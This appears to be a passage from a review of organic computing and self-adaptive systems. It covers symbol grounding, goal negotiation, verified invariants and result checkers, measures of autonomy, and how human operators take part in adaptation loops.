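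So adding symbols is not enough if the system still has to distinguish every situation. New symbols help most when they stand for something that recurs or matters and let the system leave out the rest. For example, "Green wave from the station to the bridge" can replace the settings of five junctions. Unusual situations will still need long descriptions, but the system should seldom have to use them.

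The argument also doesn't settle who should invent the symbols, since developers could add them in a software update. Bellman and colleagues gave this task to the system because developers cannot foresee which symbols it will need and may no longer be there when it needs them. Shorter descriptions require operators to learn more symbols. In the example with a trillion situations, halving the length of the descriptions takes ten times as many.

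How hard new symbols are to learn depends on where they come from. Some abbreviate an expression in the original language, as "green wave" does, and an engineer can always expand them to check what they mean. Others, such as S47, stand for a category that the system has learned from data and may have no exact equivalent in the developers' terms.

### Finding patterns worth naming

Bellman and colleagues proposed that a system look for recurring structures, processes and relationships, assign a symbol to each cluster of similar cases, and recognise the cluster when it appears again. Their prototype, the word-identification program, created its symbols by grammatical inference, which searches for the rules behind a sequence.

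Suppose the same three events appear repeatedly in a junction's log: a bus arrives, the side street gets a shorter green phase, and the main road gets a longer one. A program could replace the three entries with one symbol, which an engineer might later name "bus priority". Landauer and Bellman explain that such exact repetitions are relatively easy to find. It is harder to recognise two series as the same pattern if one step can take either of two forms, and harder again if a step can occur any number of times. Patterns that contain smaller copies of themselves are much harder to recognise. If the log may contain errors, the program has to work with probabilities, which takes more time.

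The prototype shows that a program can form symbols from raw sequences. But words are an easy case for human control, because people already know them and can see at once whether the program has found real ones. They can't look up the meaning of a symbol such as S47. Bellman and colleagues gave no figures for the program's accuracy in their 2008 account. The program was also not reflective, so it could not examine its own symbols and explain them.

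Seven years later, Landauer and Bellman still listed revising a symbol system as an unsolved problem. They compared it to refactoring, in which programmers reorganise existing code without changing what it does. The comparison suggests that every record, model and goal that used an old symbol should still mean the same after the revision.

### What a symbol refers to

Computers can move, copy and compare data and do limited arithmetic. Bellman and colleagues pointed out that these operations depend only on the data's form, not its meaning. This raises the symbol grounding problem, which *Symbol Grounding* (Thompson, 1997) describes as the question of how symbols that a system identifies by their form get their meaning. For example, a program can follow rules that connect "queue" with "delay" even though nothing in the rules links "queue" to cars on a road.

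Bellman and colleagues called this the hardest part of their approach. They argued that the problem is less important for organic systems because designers choose the first symbols. For example, a designer decides in advance that a pulse from a detector means a car. They added that symbols can develop from feedback, as when a system moves and registers the motion or speaks and registers the sound. Even without a general solution, engineers can build systems that perform a limited range of actions and recognise a limited range of events.

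This answer is reasonable for the first symbols but weaker for those the system invents later, which are the reason for having the three cycles. Designers may know what each detector pulse means without knowing what 10,000 clustered pulse patterns have in common.

People can control a system without settling the philosophical question of whether it understands S47, but they need to know when it will use the symbol and what it will do then. A translation into ordinary language helps if it lets them predict this, but it may be wrong. Suppose the system translates S47 as "traffic after a football match" because every case so far followed one. The symbol might stand for any large crowd leaving the stadium district within half an hour. Both translations fit all the records, so an engineer would have no reason to doubt the first until a concert ends and the system applies its match-day plan.

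The system may also be unable to correct the mistake, because the translator is only one part of the system. Fields and colleagues proved that no such part can completely represent the whole, so the translator may not have complete information about what S47 sets off elsewhere.

Meanings can also depend on the system's goal. Bellman and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who observed that a hermit crab treats the same empty shell as a refuge when it is moulting, as prey when it is hungry and as a rival when it is mating. Likewise, a traffic system might respond to the same symbol by lengthening a green phase when its goal is to reduce delay, and by shortening it when its goal is to keep cars out of the city centre. So a translation that is right under one goal may mislead people under another.

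Engineers could test a translation much as they test a model, by describing new situations in ordinary language, predicting whether the system will use S47 in each, and comparing their predictions with what it does. The best test cases would be those for which rival translations lead to different predictions, such as the concert. These tests cannot prove that a translation is right, and engineers would have to repeat them whenever the symbol changed, but they provide evidence that does not depend on the system's account of itself.

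### Negotiating goals

People also need shared terms because they cannot reliably infer a system's goals by watching it. Bellman studied lizards and found that they could combine feeding and aggression in one fluid sequence of movements. When parts of the two behaviours conflicted, the animals substituted other movements. An action can therefore serve several goals, and each goal can lead to many different actions. A junction that gives the main road a long green phase might be reducing delay, limiting exhaust fumes near a school, or clearing the way for an ambulance. An engineer who wants to change the length of that phase needs to know which goal it serves.

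The 2008 proposal uses negotiation to reconcile the system's local requirements with its developers' wider view. A system may give too much weight to immediate costs and neglect long-term aims. Its developers also have to consider legal, political, social and moral questions that may not appear in its models.

Suppose a city asks for an average delay below 40 seconds, and the system finds that it can meet this goal only by making cars on one side street wait for ten minutes. It could report the conflict and offer two alternatives: an average of 44 seconds with no wait longer than three minutes, or 41 seconds with no wait longer than six. The engineer, who knows that the side street leads to a hospital, chooses the first and adds a rule for ambulances. This exchange requires shared definitions of delay and waiting time, system models good enough to predict the effects of each option, and a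 record of what was agreed.

Bellman and colleagues described what such a negotiation requires but not how it would proceed. They did not specify what happens if the two sides fail to agree, whether the old goal stays in force in the meantime, or who may speak for the people when developers, users and owners want different things. They also did not state that people make the final decision, a serious omission because without that rule a system could delay a change by continuing to object.

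They explained why negotiation will often be slow. A system needs time to choose what to report and to report it, and complex states are hard to put into words, much as patients struggle to describe symptoms that a doctor cannot see. They concluded that the system needs some autonomy while communication is under way. Delays can also make a feedback process unstable. If the system proposes a goal for the morning traffic and gets its answer in the evening, the agreement may suit conditions that no longer exist.

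### Exchanging goals in terms both sides know

Later researchers have worked on more limited exchanges of goals. In *Self-Adaptation by Proactive Means-End Reasoning*, Sabatucci and Cossentino (2016) use runtime goal models to communicate requirements to a system, which then adapts itself to meet them. This lets people state what they want without prescribing how the system should achieve it.

*Flexibility in Organic Systems* considers what happens when users change a learning system's goals while it is running. The system needs to have kept knowledge that is useful under the new goals. For example, a traffic-signal plan that causes few stops but long delays scores badly while only delay counts. If the system deletes that plan and the council later decides that stops matter more, the system has to find it again.

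In *Goal-Oriented Holonics for Complex System (Self-)Integration*, Diaconescu, Frey and colleagues propose a design in which holons interact through goal-oriented requests and replies. A holon is both a whole in itself and a part of something larger, as a district's traffic network is part of a city's. The city's network might send a district a request for an average delay below 40 seconds, and the district could then send suitable requests to its junctions. The researchers propose this design for subsystems that differ widely from one another and that join or leave unpredictably, and they support it with examples from existing complex systems.

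The paper, co-written by Müller-Schloer and Tomforde, both prominent in organic computing, uses requests and replies to give negotiation a clearer form than it had in 2008. People could take part by sending a request to the topmost holon and reading its reply. This works well as long as both sides already have the terms they need. If the district replies that it cannot meet the goal because of S47, the engineer still has to find out what S47 means before deciding whether to change the request.

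## Letting systems reorganise only within verified limits

An engineer who cannot find out what S47 means can still specify what the system must never do. For example, the rule that crossing streams of traffic never get a green light at the same time uses only the developers' own terms, and it applies whatever symbols the system used to choose its plan. Wolfgang Reif and colleagues at the University of Augsburg built a design method, the Restore Invariant Approach, on such rules. Engineers write down the conditions that must hold, prove that the system either meets them or suspends normal work until they hold again, and leave all other decisions to the system. Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues (2008) presented the method in *A Specification and Construction Paradigm for Organic Computing Systems*.

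The Augsburg group wanted to use self-organising systems in aviation, railways and factory automation. Developers in these fields need proof that a system behaves as intended before they may deploy it, as Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011) explain in *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*. A supervisor that usually corrects problems does not provide this proof. The group tried to prove only that certain bad things never happen, rather than good behaviour in general, which Kantert and colleagues consider impossible to prove.

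### The corridor of correct behaviour

An invariant is a condition that should always hold while a system runs. Here it is a logical formula about the system's current state, so a program can check at any time whether it is true. The states in which it is true form the "corridor of correct behaviour", within which the system may change freely. A few formulas can separate the good configurations of twenty junctions from the bad, even though there are too many for anyone to sort one by one. The corridor resembles Schmeck's acceptance space, except that engineers describe it in a form they can use in mathematical proofs.

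If a failure makes the invariant false, the observer notifies the controller. The controller puts the affected parts into a "quiescent" state, in which they do nothing that could interfere with the change. It then searches for a configuration that makes the invariant true, installs it, and lets the parts resume normal work.

Nafz and colleagues specify what the controller has to achieve as

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ)),

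where □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Whenever the invariant INV is false, it must eventually become true again, unless Θ applies. Θ is an escape clause. The specification needs one because every broken part reduces the system's reserves, and at some point no valid configuration is left.

The strength of the specification depends on what Θ means. If Θ means that no working state can be reached, the controller must find a repair whenever one exists. But if Θ means only that the search found no solution, a controller that always gives up also meets the specification.

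### A robot loses a tool

The group's main example is a small factory cell with three robots, connected by carts that drive themselves. Each workpiece needs a hole, then a screw in the hole, and finally somebody or something to tighten the screw. Every robot has the tools for all three jobs. However, changing tools takes much longer than using them, so normally each robot does one job. Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures*, give the cell an invariant with two parts:

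- For every tool *t* that a workpiece in the cell needs, there is a robot *r* with assigned(*r*) = *t*.
- For every robot *r*, assigned(*r*) ∈ available(*r*), so no robot has been told to use a tool that is broken.

Güdemann and colleagues describe what happens when one robot loses two tools in succession:

| Event | Robot A's working tools | A's job | B's job | C's job | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
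| Normal operation | Drill, inserter, screwdriver | Insert | Drill | Tighten | True |
| A's drill breaks | Inserter, screwdriver | Insert | Drill | Tighten | True |
| A's inserter breaks | Screwdriver | Insert | Drill | Tighten | False |
| Controller assigns new jobs | Screwdriver | Tighten | Drill | Insert | True |

The broken drill has no effect because A was not using it. When the inserter breaks, A and C swap jobs, and the carts take workpieces from B to C and then to A. The controller finds such solutions with a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. In a slightly larger cell with three robots, five carts and two stores, finding a solution took a couple of seconds. A conventional production line would have stopped until someone repaired it.

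These tests were simulations. Hoffmann, Nafz and colleagues describe the software layers for such a cell in *Developing Self-Organizing Robotic Cells using Organic Computing Principles*, and add that the method suits only reorganisations that are not time-critical. A two-second delay is acceptable when a factory is waiting for new jobs to be assigned, but too long when a robot arm is about to hit something.

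The cell can compensate for any two broken tools. A third breakage can stop it if all three drills are gone or one robot has no tools left, but it could survive as many as six if each robot still had a different tool. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend calculating the smallest combinations of failures that would stop production, because it matters where the spare tools are. Three drills on one robot protect the cell against a broken drill but not against the loss of that robot.

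The invariant can also be too strict. If a whole robot failed, the other two could still do all three jobs by changing tools, though more slowly. But the two-part invariant assumes one assigned tool per robot, so the cell would stay idle. The 2008 model avoids this by allowing a robot to have several roles.

### Repairing only the affected part

A central solver is practical only for small systems, because the number of possible assignments can grow exponentially with the number of machines. Nafz and colleagues therefore developed a method in which the machine that detects a problem recruits its neighbours until the group can solve it.

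Suppose four machines in a row do jobs N, M, O and P, and the second can no longer do M. It first contacts the machine before it, which cannot do M either, and then the one after it, which can. The second and third machines swap jobs. The first and last keep theirs but change where they send or collect workpieces. The rest of the factory keeps working throughout. If a machine fails completely, its neighbours detect that its regular "alive" messages have stopped and start the search themselves.

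Nafz and colleagues state that a repair which restores the invariant within the group also restores it for the whole system. Any proof of this must assume that nothing outside the group fails during the repair. The assumption is reasonable for a worn drill but less so for a power cut, which may disable machines in several places at once.

### Checking the answer instead of the search

Proving that the search is correct would often be impractical. One of the group's controllers used Kodkod, a constraint solver with about 40,000 lines of code. Another used a genetic algorithm, which is an evolutionary search like Prothmann's but sometimes returns an invalid result. In *Ensuring Correct Self-Reconfiguration in Safety-Critical Applications by Verified Result Checking*, Fischer, Nafz and colleagues (2011) leave both unverified and add a small program, the result checker, that tests each proposed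 configuration against the invariant before the system can use it.

This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. Assigning jobs to machines is a constraint satisfaction problem, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. But a program can check a proposed assignment by going through the machines and their jobs one by one.

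Fischer and colleagues derived the checker from the invariant, with one procedure for each condition. They then used KIV, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, to show that a procedure always finishes and returns "correct" exactly when its condition holds. For the condition that machines get only jobs they can do, the proof needed five lemmas (intermediate results) of about 25 steps each, and KIV automated 77 per cent of the steps.

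If the checker rejects a configuration, the controller can run the genetic algorithm again, since its random choices will probably lead to a different result. A solver that always gives the same answer needs an extra condition that excludes the rejected configuration. The checker can also count the machines that violate each condition, which helps the genetic algorithm improve its next attempt.

Engineers can replace the search algorithm, even during operation, without repeating the proof. Nafz and colleagues list neural networks and learning classifier systems among the methods that could propose configurations. This is a major strength of the approach, because even an opaque learned component can be used if a simple program can check its output. Prothmann's traffic system achieved something similar by representing signal plans so that the search could produce only valid ones. A result checker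 is useful when no such representation is available.

However, the proof covers only the checker as written in KIV's logical language, but the factory runs a Java translation. Fischer and colleagues kept the structure the same to reduce the risk of mistakes, but engineers still have to trust the translation, the Java system and the computer.

### What the proof covers

For the production cell, the property to prove is that every workpiece is processed in the right order and none leaves unfinished. That is, the steps already applied to a workpiece in the cell must be the first steps of its task, in order, and a workpiece in the store must have gone through the whole task.

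Nafz and colleagues split the proof between the controller and the robots, with each side relying on the other's guarantees. The controller must guarantee that the invariant holds whenever it lets a robot resume work, and that it changes job assignments only while the robots are quiescent. Each robot must guarantee that it processes workpieces in the right order, never changes its own assignment, and stays quiescent until the controller releases it.

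A theorem about such "rely/guarantee" specifications shows that this reasoning is not circular, although it appears to be. All the guarantees hold at the start, and each component meets its own for as long as the others have met theirs, so no component can be the first to break one. The theorem applies to any finite number of robots, even if that number changes during operation, and engineers need only one proof for each type of robot.

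The proof allows for the environment breaking or repairing tools at any moment. But it assumes that only the controller changes the robots' assignments and that nothing interferes with the robots' internal data. It therefore doesn't cover an intruder who rewrites an assignment or a memory fault that corrupts one.

The proof also covers only safety (nothing bad happens), not liveness (something good eventually happens). A cell that stops at the first broken tool and never restarts still counts as safe, because it has not processed any workpiece wrongly. Nafz and colleagues consider safety the most important property of these systems, and point out that no system can guarantee progress if failures may occur arbitrarily often. Still, a factory owner would want to know how often the cell will stand still, which the proof does not establish.

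The same researchers also apply the method to a system that cannot simply stop, a group of small power plants whose combined output has to match demand. Here a quiescent plant keeps following its old schedule until it gets a new one. A valid schedule must respect each plant's minimum and maximum output and how fast that output can change. For example, a plant producing 40 megawatts that can change by 10 per time step must not be scheduled to produce 60 in the next step. But the proof that supply matches demand depends on forecasts being good enough and on the plants together being able to produce enough power. These conditions are most likely to fail on a windless winter evening, when the guarantee matters most.

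### Checking the options while the system runs

An invariant separates valid configurations from invalid ones, but many goals concern averages and probabilities. A wireless network, for instance, will always lose some data, and its owner may want to keep the average loss below a limit. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes a system that estimates the effects of its options while running, then picks the best one that meets its goals.

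They tested it on a network of 15 battery-powered sensor units at the university in Leuven, Belgium. The units monitor rooms and pass their data to a central station, often through other units. The system could change each unit's transmission power and how the unit divided its data between routes. It had to keep the average loss of data packets below 10 per cent and, within that limit, use as little energy as possible. In each of the network's nine-and-a-half-minute cycles, the system had at most eight minutes to examine up to 216 options.

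Conventional model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Weyns and Iftikhar used statistical model checking, which runs the model many times with random events and counts the results. The answer is an estimate with a margin of error ε and a probability α that the true value lies outside that margin. A standard bound for the number of runs is

*n* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and α = 10 per cent, this gives about 15,000 runs. The tool they used needs fewer because it stops as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Under the formula, a margin five times smaller requires 25 times as many runs. The measurements agree well with this, since reducing the margin from five points to one increased the time for one check from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds, a factor of about 24.

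Weyns and Iftikhar compared three ways of running the real network, each for 12 hours:

| Method | Average packet loss | Average energy use (coulombs) | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transmission power, all routes | 2.6% | 17.2 | No adaptation |
| Statistical model checking | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive model checking | 6.1% | 13.3 | 480 seconds |

All three approaches met the limit on packet loss. Statistical checking used 27 per cent less energy than the fixed setting commonly used in practice. The exhaustive method gave exact results for its model but had time to check only about eight of the 216 options, so it usually missed the best one. Statistical checking was more useful in this case because it covered all the options, though its results were approximate.

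This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the network was real. But the number of options grows quickly with the size of the network, and 25 units would have 7,776. At the speed measured here, checking them all would take over 22 minutes, and only eight are available. Each estimate also has up to a 10 per cent chance of being off by more than a percentage point, so about 20 of the 216 estimates could be off by that much, and an option may score well partly by chance. The average loss was 4.9 per cent and the limit was 10, which left plenty of room for such errors.

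The method also has engineers verify a model of the feedback loop before deployment, for example to show that the loop always starts an adaptation when a goal is violated. The system then executes this model directly, which avoids the translation into Java that the Augsburg checker needed. However, the program that executes the model must also be correct, and Weyns and Iftikhar tested it extensively but did not prove it correct.

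### Guarantees from control theory

Antonio Filieri, Martina Maggio and others have applied control theory to self-adaptive software. The method suits systems where a numerical setting has a roughly proportional effect on a measured result. Engineers can then calculate how fast the system will approach its goal and how wrong their model can be before the system fails to approach it.

Suppose a program processes video, and its speed *y* in frames per second is *a* times the processor time *u* it receives. The goal is a speed of *r*. In each step *k*, the controller sets

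*u*(*k*) = *u*(*k* − 1) + ((1 − *p*)/*a*) · (*r* − *y*(*k*)),

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. If the model is right, each step multiplies the remaining error by *p*. With *p* = 0.5 and a goal of 100 frames per second, a program running at 60 will reach 80, then 90, then 95.

If the true effect of processor time is Δ times the estimate, each step multiplies the error by 1 − Δ(1 − *p*) instead. The error still shrinks as long as

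0 < Δ < 2/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.5, the controller stays stable as long as the true effect is less than four times the estimate. Beyond that limit, each correction overshoots the target speed by more than the last. Choosing *p* = 0.9 raises the limit to 20 times the estimate but makes the controller much slower, because it removes only a tenth of the error per step.

This guarantee includes progress towards the goal, which the proof for the production cell does not. The amount of model error it tolerates is also known in advance. But the guarantee fails if the program needs more processor time than the computer has. It also does not help with choices such as which robot should drill, because there are no intermediate values between drilling and tightening. Large systems could combine the methods, with a control loop for the speed of each robot and an invariant for their jobs.

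### Rules that nobody wrote down

These guarantees cover only the properties that someone has written down. Güdemann and colleagues found that new roles in their own production cell could send two carts on routes where they collide, because the invariant did not take the factory's layout into account. Each robot would still have had a working tool, and every proof would still have been valid. They considered this a common problem when software represents physical objects, and thought each application would need its own solution. They also left open how to show in general that an invariant correctly separates good states from bad ones.

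At one point in the sensor network, the best option for packet loss and energy would have delayed 14.9 per cent of the data beyond its cycle. When Weyns and Iftikhar limited this delay to 5 per cent, the system chose an option with an expected delay of 4.8 per cent and slightly higher energy use. The first option met every goal the system had been given before the limit was added, so it was not an error.

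False sensor readings cause similar problems, as with the corroded detector cable at the junction. If a drill is blunt but its sensor reports that it works, the invariant stays true, and the store fills with workpieces that the software records as correctly drilled. Weyns and Iftikhar acknowledge more generally that a choice of options is only as good as the models behind it, and they call for testing as well as proof.

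Defenders of these methods can reply that people can at least inspect and correct a written rule. In ActivFORMS, an operator can load a new goal and new verified models while the network is running. The software waits until the feedback loop is idle, replaces the models, and continues. People can therefore reliably correct an omission, but only after somebody has noticed it.

Systems can also monitor the assumptions behind their guarantees. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes a method by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde in which engineers list the obstacles that could prevent a system from reaching its goals. The system measures how often each one occurs, calculates the effect on its main goals, and switches to other countermeasures if necessary. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tried this on ambulance dispatching. If ambulances got stuck in traffic more often than the designers had assumed, the system could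 detect this before response times became unacceptable. Monitoring works well for assumptions that become false over time, but it does not detect obstacles the engineers failed to list.

For unforeseen cases, designers can provide a fallback that relies on few assumptions. ActivFORMS uses a preset safe configuration if it finds no valid option in time. A more detailed model of the power plants would let the controller disconnect some customers when supply runs short. Mahdavi Hezavehi gives the example of small drones that respond to instability by stabilising themselves, circling, or landing where they are. Each of these responses can do harm, since circling uses up the battery and the nearest place to land may be a busy road. She finds that self-adaptive systems rarely estimate such risks when they choose between options. A fallback can therefore stay within every verified limit and still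 be the wrong choice in a particular place, which is a reason to let a person overrule it when there is time.

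## How much control people should keep, and when they should use it

A person can overrule a bad fallback only if the designers have provided a way to do it and the person acts in time. Tomforde and colleagues reject both full autonomy and zero autonomy. They argue that the user must always keep ultimate control, while the system makes the detailed decisions and asks for help when it needs it, often because objectives conflict. Schmeck had earlier proposed describing where a system stands between these extremes with two numbers, one for how much control people have and one for how much they use.

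### The control people have

The first measure compares the number of configurations a system can choose for itself with the number of settings a user can choose from outside. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these counts into bits, *V*ᵢ for the internal configurations and *V*ₑ for the external settings. Schmeck's static degree of autonomy is

α = (*V*ᵢ − *V*ₑ) / *V*ᵢ.

Suppose the controller at a road junction can choose among about a million signal settings, so specifying one takes about 20 bits. The traffic engineer can only set the controller's goals, by picking one of 16 combinations of weights for delay, stops and queue length, which takes 4 bits. Then α = (20 − 4)/20 = 0.8. If the engineer had no choice, *V*ₑ would be 0 and α would be 1. Schmeck called this full autonomy and considered it undesirable, because nobody outside could control the system.

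The difference *V*ᵢ − *V*ₑ also indicates how much work the system saves people. Schmeck wanted upper levels of control to offer fewer and more abstract options than lower ones, and by that standard a high α is good.

But Schmeck also let users change a system's internal settings directly. If the engineer can set the goals and also overwrite all 20 bits of the signal settings, *V*ₑ rises to 24 and α falls to −0.2. Schmeck noted that α can be negative. The junction behaves exactly as before when the engineer does nothing, so a negative value doesn't mean it has become worse at running itself. But the engineer now has almost 17 million options, far too many to search during a traffic jam. Most engineers would probably want a short menu of goals for ordinary days and the full set of overrides for emergencies. The value of α doesn't show whether they have both, because 24 bits of raw settings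 with no menu would give the same result.

### The control people use

Schmeck's second measure, the dynamic degree of autonomy, counts the control actions that occur between two times *t*₁ and *t*₂:

β = ∫ (*v*ᵢ(*t*) − *v*ₑ(*t*)) d*t* / ∫ *v*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*,

where *v*ᵢ is the number of bits of control exerted inside the system at time *t*, *v*ₑ is the number that comes from the user, and both integrals run from *t*₁ to *t*₂. If the junction's controller picks a new 20-bit setting 50 times a day, it contributes 1,000 bits. If the engineer answers ten yes-or-no questions that day, that adds 10 bits, and β = (1,000 − 10)/1,000 = 0.99.

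In these terms, Schmeck's controlled self-organisation combines a small static degree with a high dynamic degree. The engineer who can overwrite every setting but sends only 10 bits a day fits this description, since α is −0.2 and β is 0.99. For the engineer who can only choose from the menu of 16 goals, β is the same but α is 0.8, which is hard to call small. Schmeck gave no threshold for either degree.

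This is a sensible ideal for a traffic department with several hundred junctions and a few engineers. It gives the engineers wide powers without making daily traffic depend on their attention. The numbers are less useful for checking whether a particular system meets the ideal.

### What a count of bits leaves out

A stop switch provides one bit of control. Adding one to the menu of goals raises *V*ₑ from 4 bits to 5 and lowers α from 0.8 to 0.75. A switch between green phases of 30 and 31 seconds would lower α by the same amount. The dynamic measure also ignores how much a choice matters. If the engineer shuts the controller down at noon, the controller has contributed 500 bits by then and the engineer one, so β is 0.998. That value indicates almost complete autonomy, even though a person switched the system off for half the day.

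Designers can also raise β without changing anything that matters to people. If the controller picks a setting 100 times a day instead of 50, β rises from 0.99 to 0.995 while the engineer does the same work as before. A high β may also mean either that the engineer watched the junction all day and found nothing to correct, or that the engineer wasn't watching.

The measures are hardest to apply when a system has no fixed set of parts. Würtz, Bellman and colleagues (2010), in *Special Issue on Organic Computing*, describe a "hovering data cloud", a collection of data that forms in a motorway jam and persists while individual cars join and leave. In simulations, decisions made by such clouds significantly improved traffic flow. If each car adds 3 bits of possible configurations and the police have 4 bits of control, α rises from 0.987 for a jam of 100 cars to 0.993 for one of 200. The police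 have the same controls in both jams, but each control has to influence twice as many cars in the larger one.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed an older scale of automation in the 1970s based on who takes the initiative. At one level, the machine acts only if a person approves. At a higher level, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. Both approval and veto are one-bit answers, but if the operator is busy and doesn't respond, the first machine waits while the second goes ahead. Designers who want to keep people in control of a particular decision need to choose what happens when no one responds, and α is no help in making that choice.

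Schmeck's survival space, the set of states from which a system can still recover, could be the basis for a more direct test. Engineers could list dangerous states and time how long an operator takes to bring the system back from each. A stop switch that prevents a collision within two seconds would score much higher on this test than a menu of traffic-light green times. Like the proofs of robustness, the test covers only the states that somebody has listed, but it measures what people can achieve with their controls.

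### People as part of the loop

Any such test depends on who the operator is. Schmeck's measures don't describe the user, so 24 bits of control count the same for a rested expert at the desk and an exhausted trainee at home. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), Cámara, Moreno and Garlan instead modelled people as parts of the feedback loop. People can act as sensors by reporting things that are hard to measure automatically, take part in decisions, or carry out changes that the system cannot make itself. The model covers the last of these roles.

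Its example is DCAS, a product of the company Critical Software that collects data from equipment such as wind towers and solar panels. Computers called processor nodes request readings from the devices, and when too many new devices join, the system needs another node. It can get one in two ways:

| | Operator adds a node | System activates a prepared node |
|---|---|---|
| Devices it can serve | New ones and those already connected | New ones only |
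| Gain in data requests per second | 150 | 80 |
| Added cost per hour | $1 | $1 |
| Time allowed | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |

The operator achieves more because a person can redistribute all the devices, while the automatic routine cannot move those already attached to a node. DCAS also makes two smaller adaptations without anyone's help, polling slow devices less often and making better use of existing nodes. Only a research prototype could add a node automatically. So in the industrial system, people added nodes, a change that affected several machines at once, while software made the local adjustments.

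Whether the system should ask the operator depends on three factors, which Cámara and colleagues adapted from research on computer security. *Opportunity* covers the conditions that must hold before anyone can do the task. Here, an operator has to be on site and not busy with something else. *Willingness* covers passing influences such as stress, and *capability* covers lasting ones such as training. If the opportunity exists, the probability that the operator succeeds is

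*p* = *c*(*t*) · (10 − *s*)/10,

where *s* is the operator's stress on a scale from 0 to 10 and *t* the level of training on a scale from 0 to 1. The capability *c*(*t*) is *t*/3 for training below 0.4, *t* itself between 0.4 and 0.8, and 1 above 0.8. An operator with training of 0.7 and stress of 3 therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With training of 0.9, the same operator would reach 0.7. A calm but poorly trained operator, with *t* at 0.3, succeeds only one time in ten.

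### What the calculation found

Cámara and colleagues modelled the situation as a game between the environment and the system, which included its operator. They used PRISM-games, a program that calculates the best result a player can guarantee whatever the other player does, although the environment in this model only kept time. Each step's score weighted performance at 0.8 and low cost at 0.2, and the program added up the scores over 200 time steps. It repeated this calculation across a grid of training and stress levels.

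| Strategy | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Always use the automatic routine | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Use whichever is better for this operator | 118.17 |

Asking the operator was better than using the automatic routine in about 45 per cent of the cases on the grid, but never when training was below 0.4 or stress above 8. Choosing case by case improved the score by 4.8 per cent over the automatic routine and by 3.1 per cent over always asking. Cámara and colleagues report improvements of nearly 8 per cent over both. However, their figure comes from the average gap between the better and worse option in each case, which is larger than the gain over either fixed strategy.

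The experiment shows that a system can, in principle, benefit from taking the operator's condition into account. It gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be in a real control room, because no people took part and the researchers chose the formula for *p* themselves. The 45 per cent figure also weights every combination on the grid equally, including a completely untrained operator under maximum stress, whom a company would be unlikely to put in charge. Cámara and colleagues planned live experiments to validate the results.

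### When the wait is worth it

If the operator fails, the strategy falls back on the automatic routine. Asking first therefore costs mainly time, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the benefit of either method begins only when its allotted time is over, and the system counts extra data requests over a period of *T* seconds. The automatic routine then yields 80(*T* − 10) extra requests. Asking first yields 150(*T* − 50) if the operator succeeds and 80(*T* − 60) if the operator fails. Asking is better on average if

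*p* > 4,000 / (70*T* − 2,700).

Over a period of 100 seconds, asking the operator is worthwhile only if the operator has at least a 93 per cent chance of success. Over a period of 200 seconds the threshold falls to 35 per cent, and over an hour it falls to less than 2 per cent. A slow response is therefore a strong reason to automate when the result is urgent, but a weak one when a better configuration will stay in place for hours. The length of the run also strongly affects how often asking the operator gives the better result in an experiment like this one.

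The calculation doesn't account for serious harm during the wait. In this example, waiting causes only a temporary loss of data, but a robot arm could hit somebody within the 50 seconds. The calculation also ignores the operator's time, as does the original model, where only the nodes cost money. A system that followed this calculation would interrupt its operator for almost any lasting improvement, and an operator who receives forty such requests a day will soon stop reading them carefully.

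Fifty seconds also seems optimistic for a task in which the operator has to reassign devices, restart the affected nodes and deploy a new one. Some of the delay comes from having to understand an unfamiliar situation. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, therefore consider warning operators before they are needed, so that they can start thinking about the task. A traffic system that predicts a junction will miss its target in ten minutes could tell the engineer now. If the problem then resolves itself, the warning will have taken some of the engineer's attention unnecessarily.

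### Who directs whom

In *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues argue that a system should adapt how it involves operators to their training, attention and ability. To do this, the system needs up-to-date information about its operators. Training records are easy to obtain, but stress is harder to measure, and monitoring staff closely enough to estimate their stress might well increase it.

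People can also take part in an adaptation without controlling it. In the DCAS model, the software decides that the system needs a new node, selects an available operator and sends a text message naming the node to deploy. The model also assumes that the operator shares the system's goals. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have motives that conflict with official policy, and they planned to model operators as separate players. In some cases, though, an operator's refusal is the safeguard that organic computing researchers wanted to preserve. For example, an operator may refuse to switch on a node because they know a technician is working on it.

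A system can reasonably use a model of its operators to decide when to ask them for help, but it should not use that model to decide whether to obey them. Otherwise an engineer whom the software rates as stressed could lose the ability to intervene during an emergency, when almost everyone is stressed. In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues write of fears about the "unbridled adoption" of autonomous decision mechanisms. Giving people tasks without authority would do little to address those fears.

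*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), by Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues, gives people a larger role. It adds abilities to every part of the MAPE-K loop so that people and machines can work as a team. The additions are based on eight "teaming factors", such as adaptability and common ground.

Suppose a drone is searching a river for a missing swimmer. Under this design, it would report to the operator what it is doing and what it plans to do next. If it detected a shape in the water but had little confidence that it was a person, it would send the operator the image to check. If wind made the planned route impossible, the operator and the drone would work out a new one together, and the operator might add that swimmers in this river usually drift towards the eastern bank. The drone would have to respond to directions as the operator expects, and the two would need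 a shared understanding of each other's intentions and of what the drone can do.

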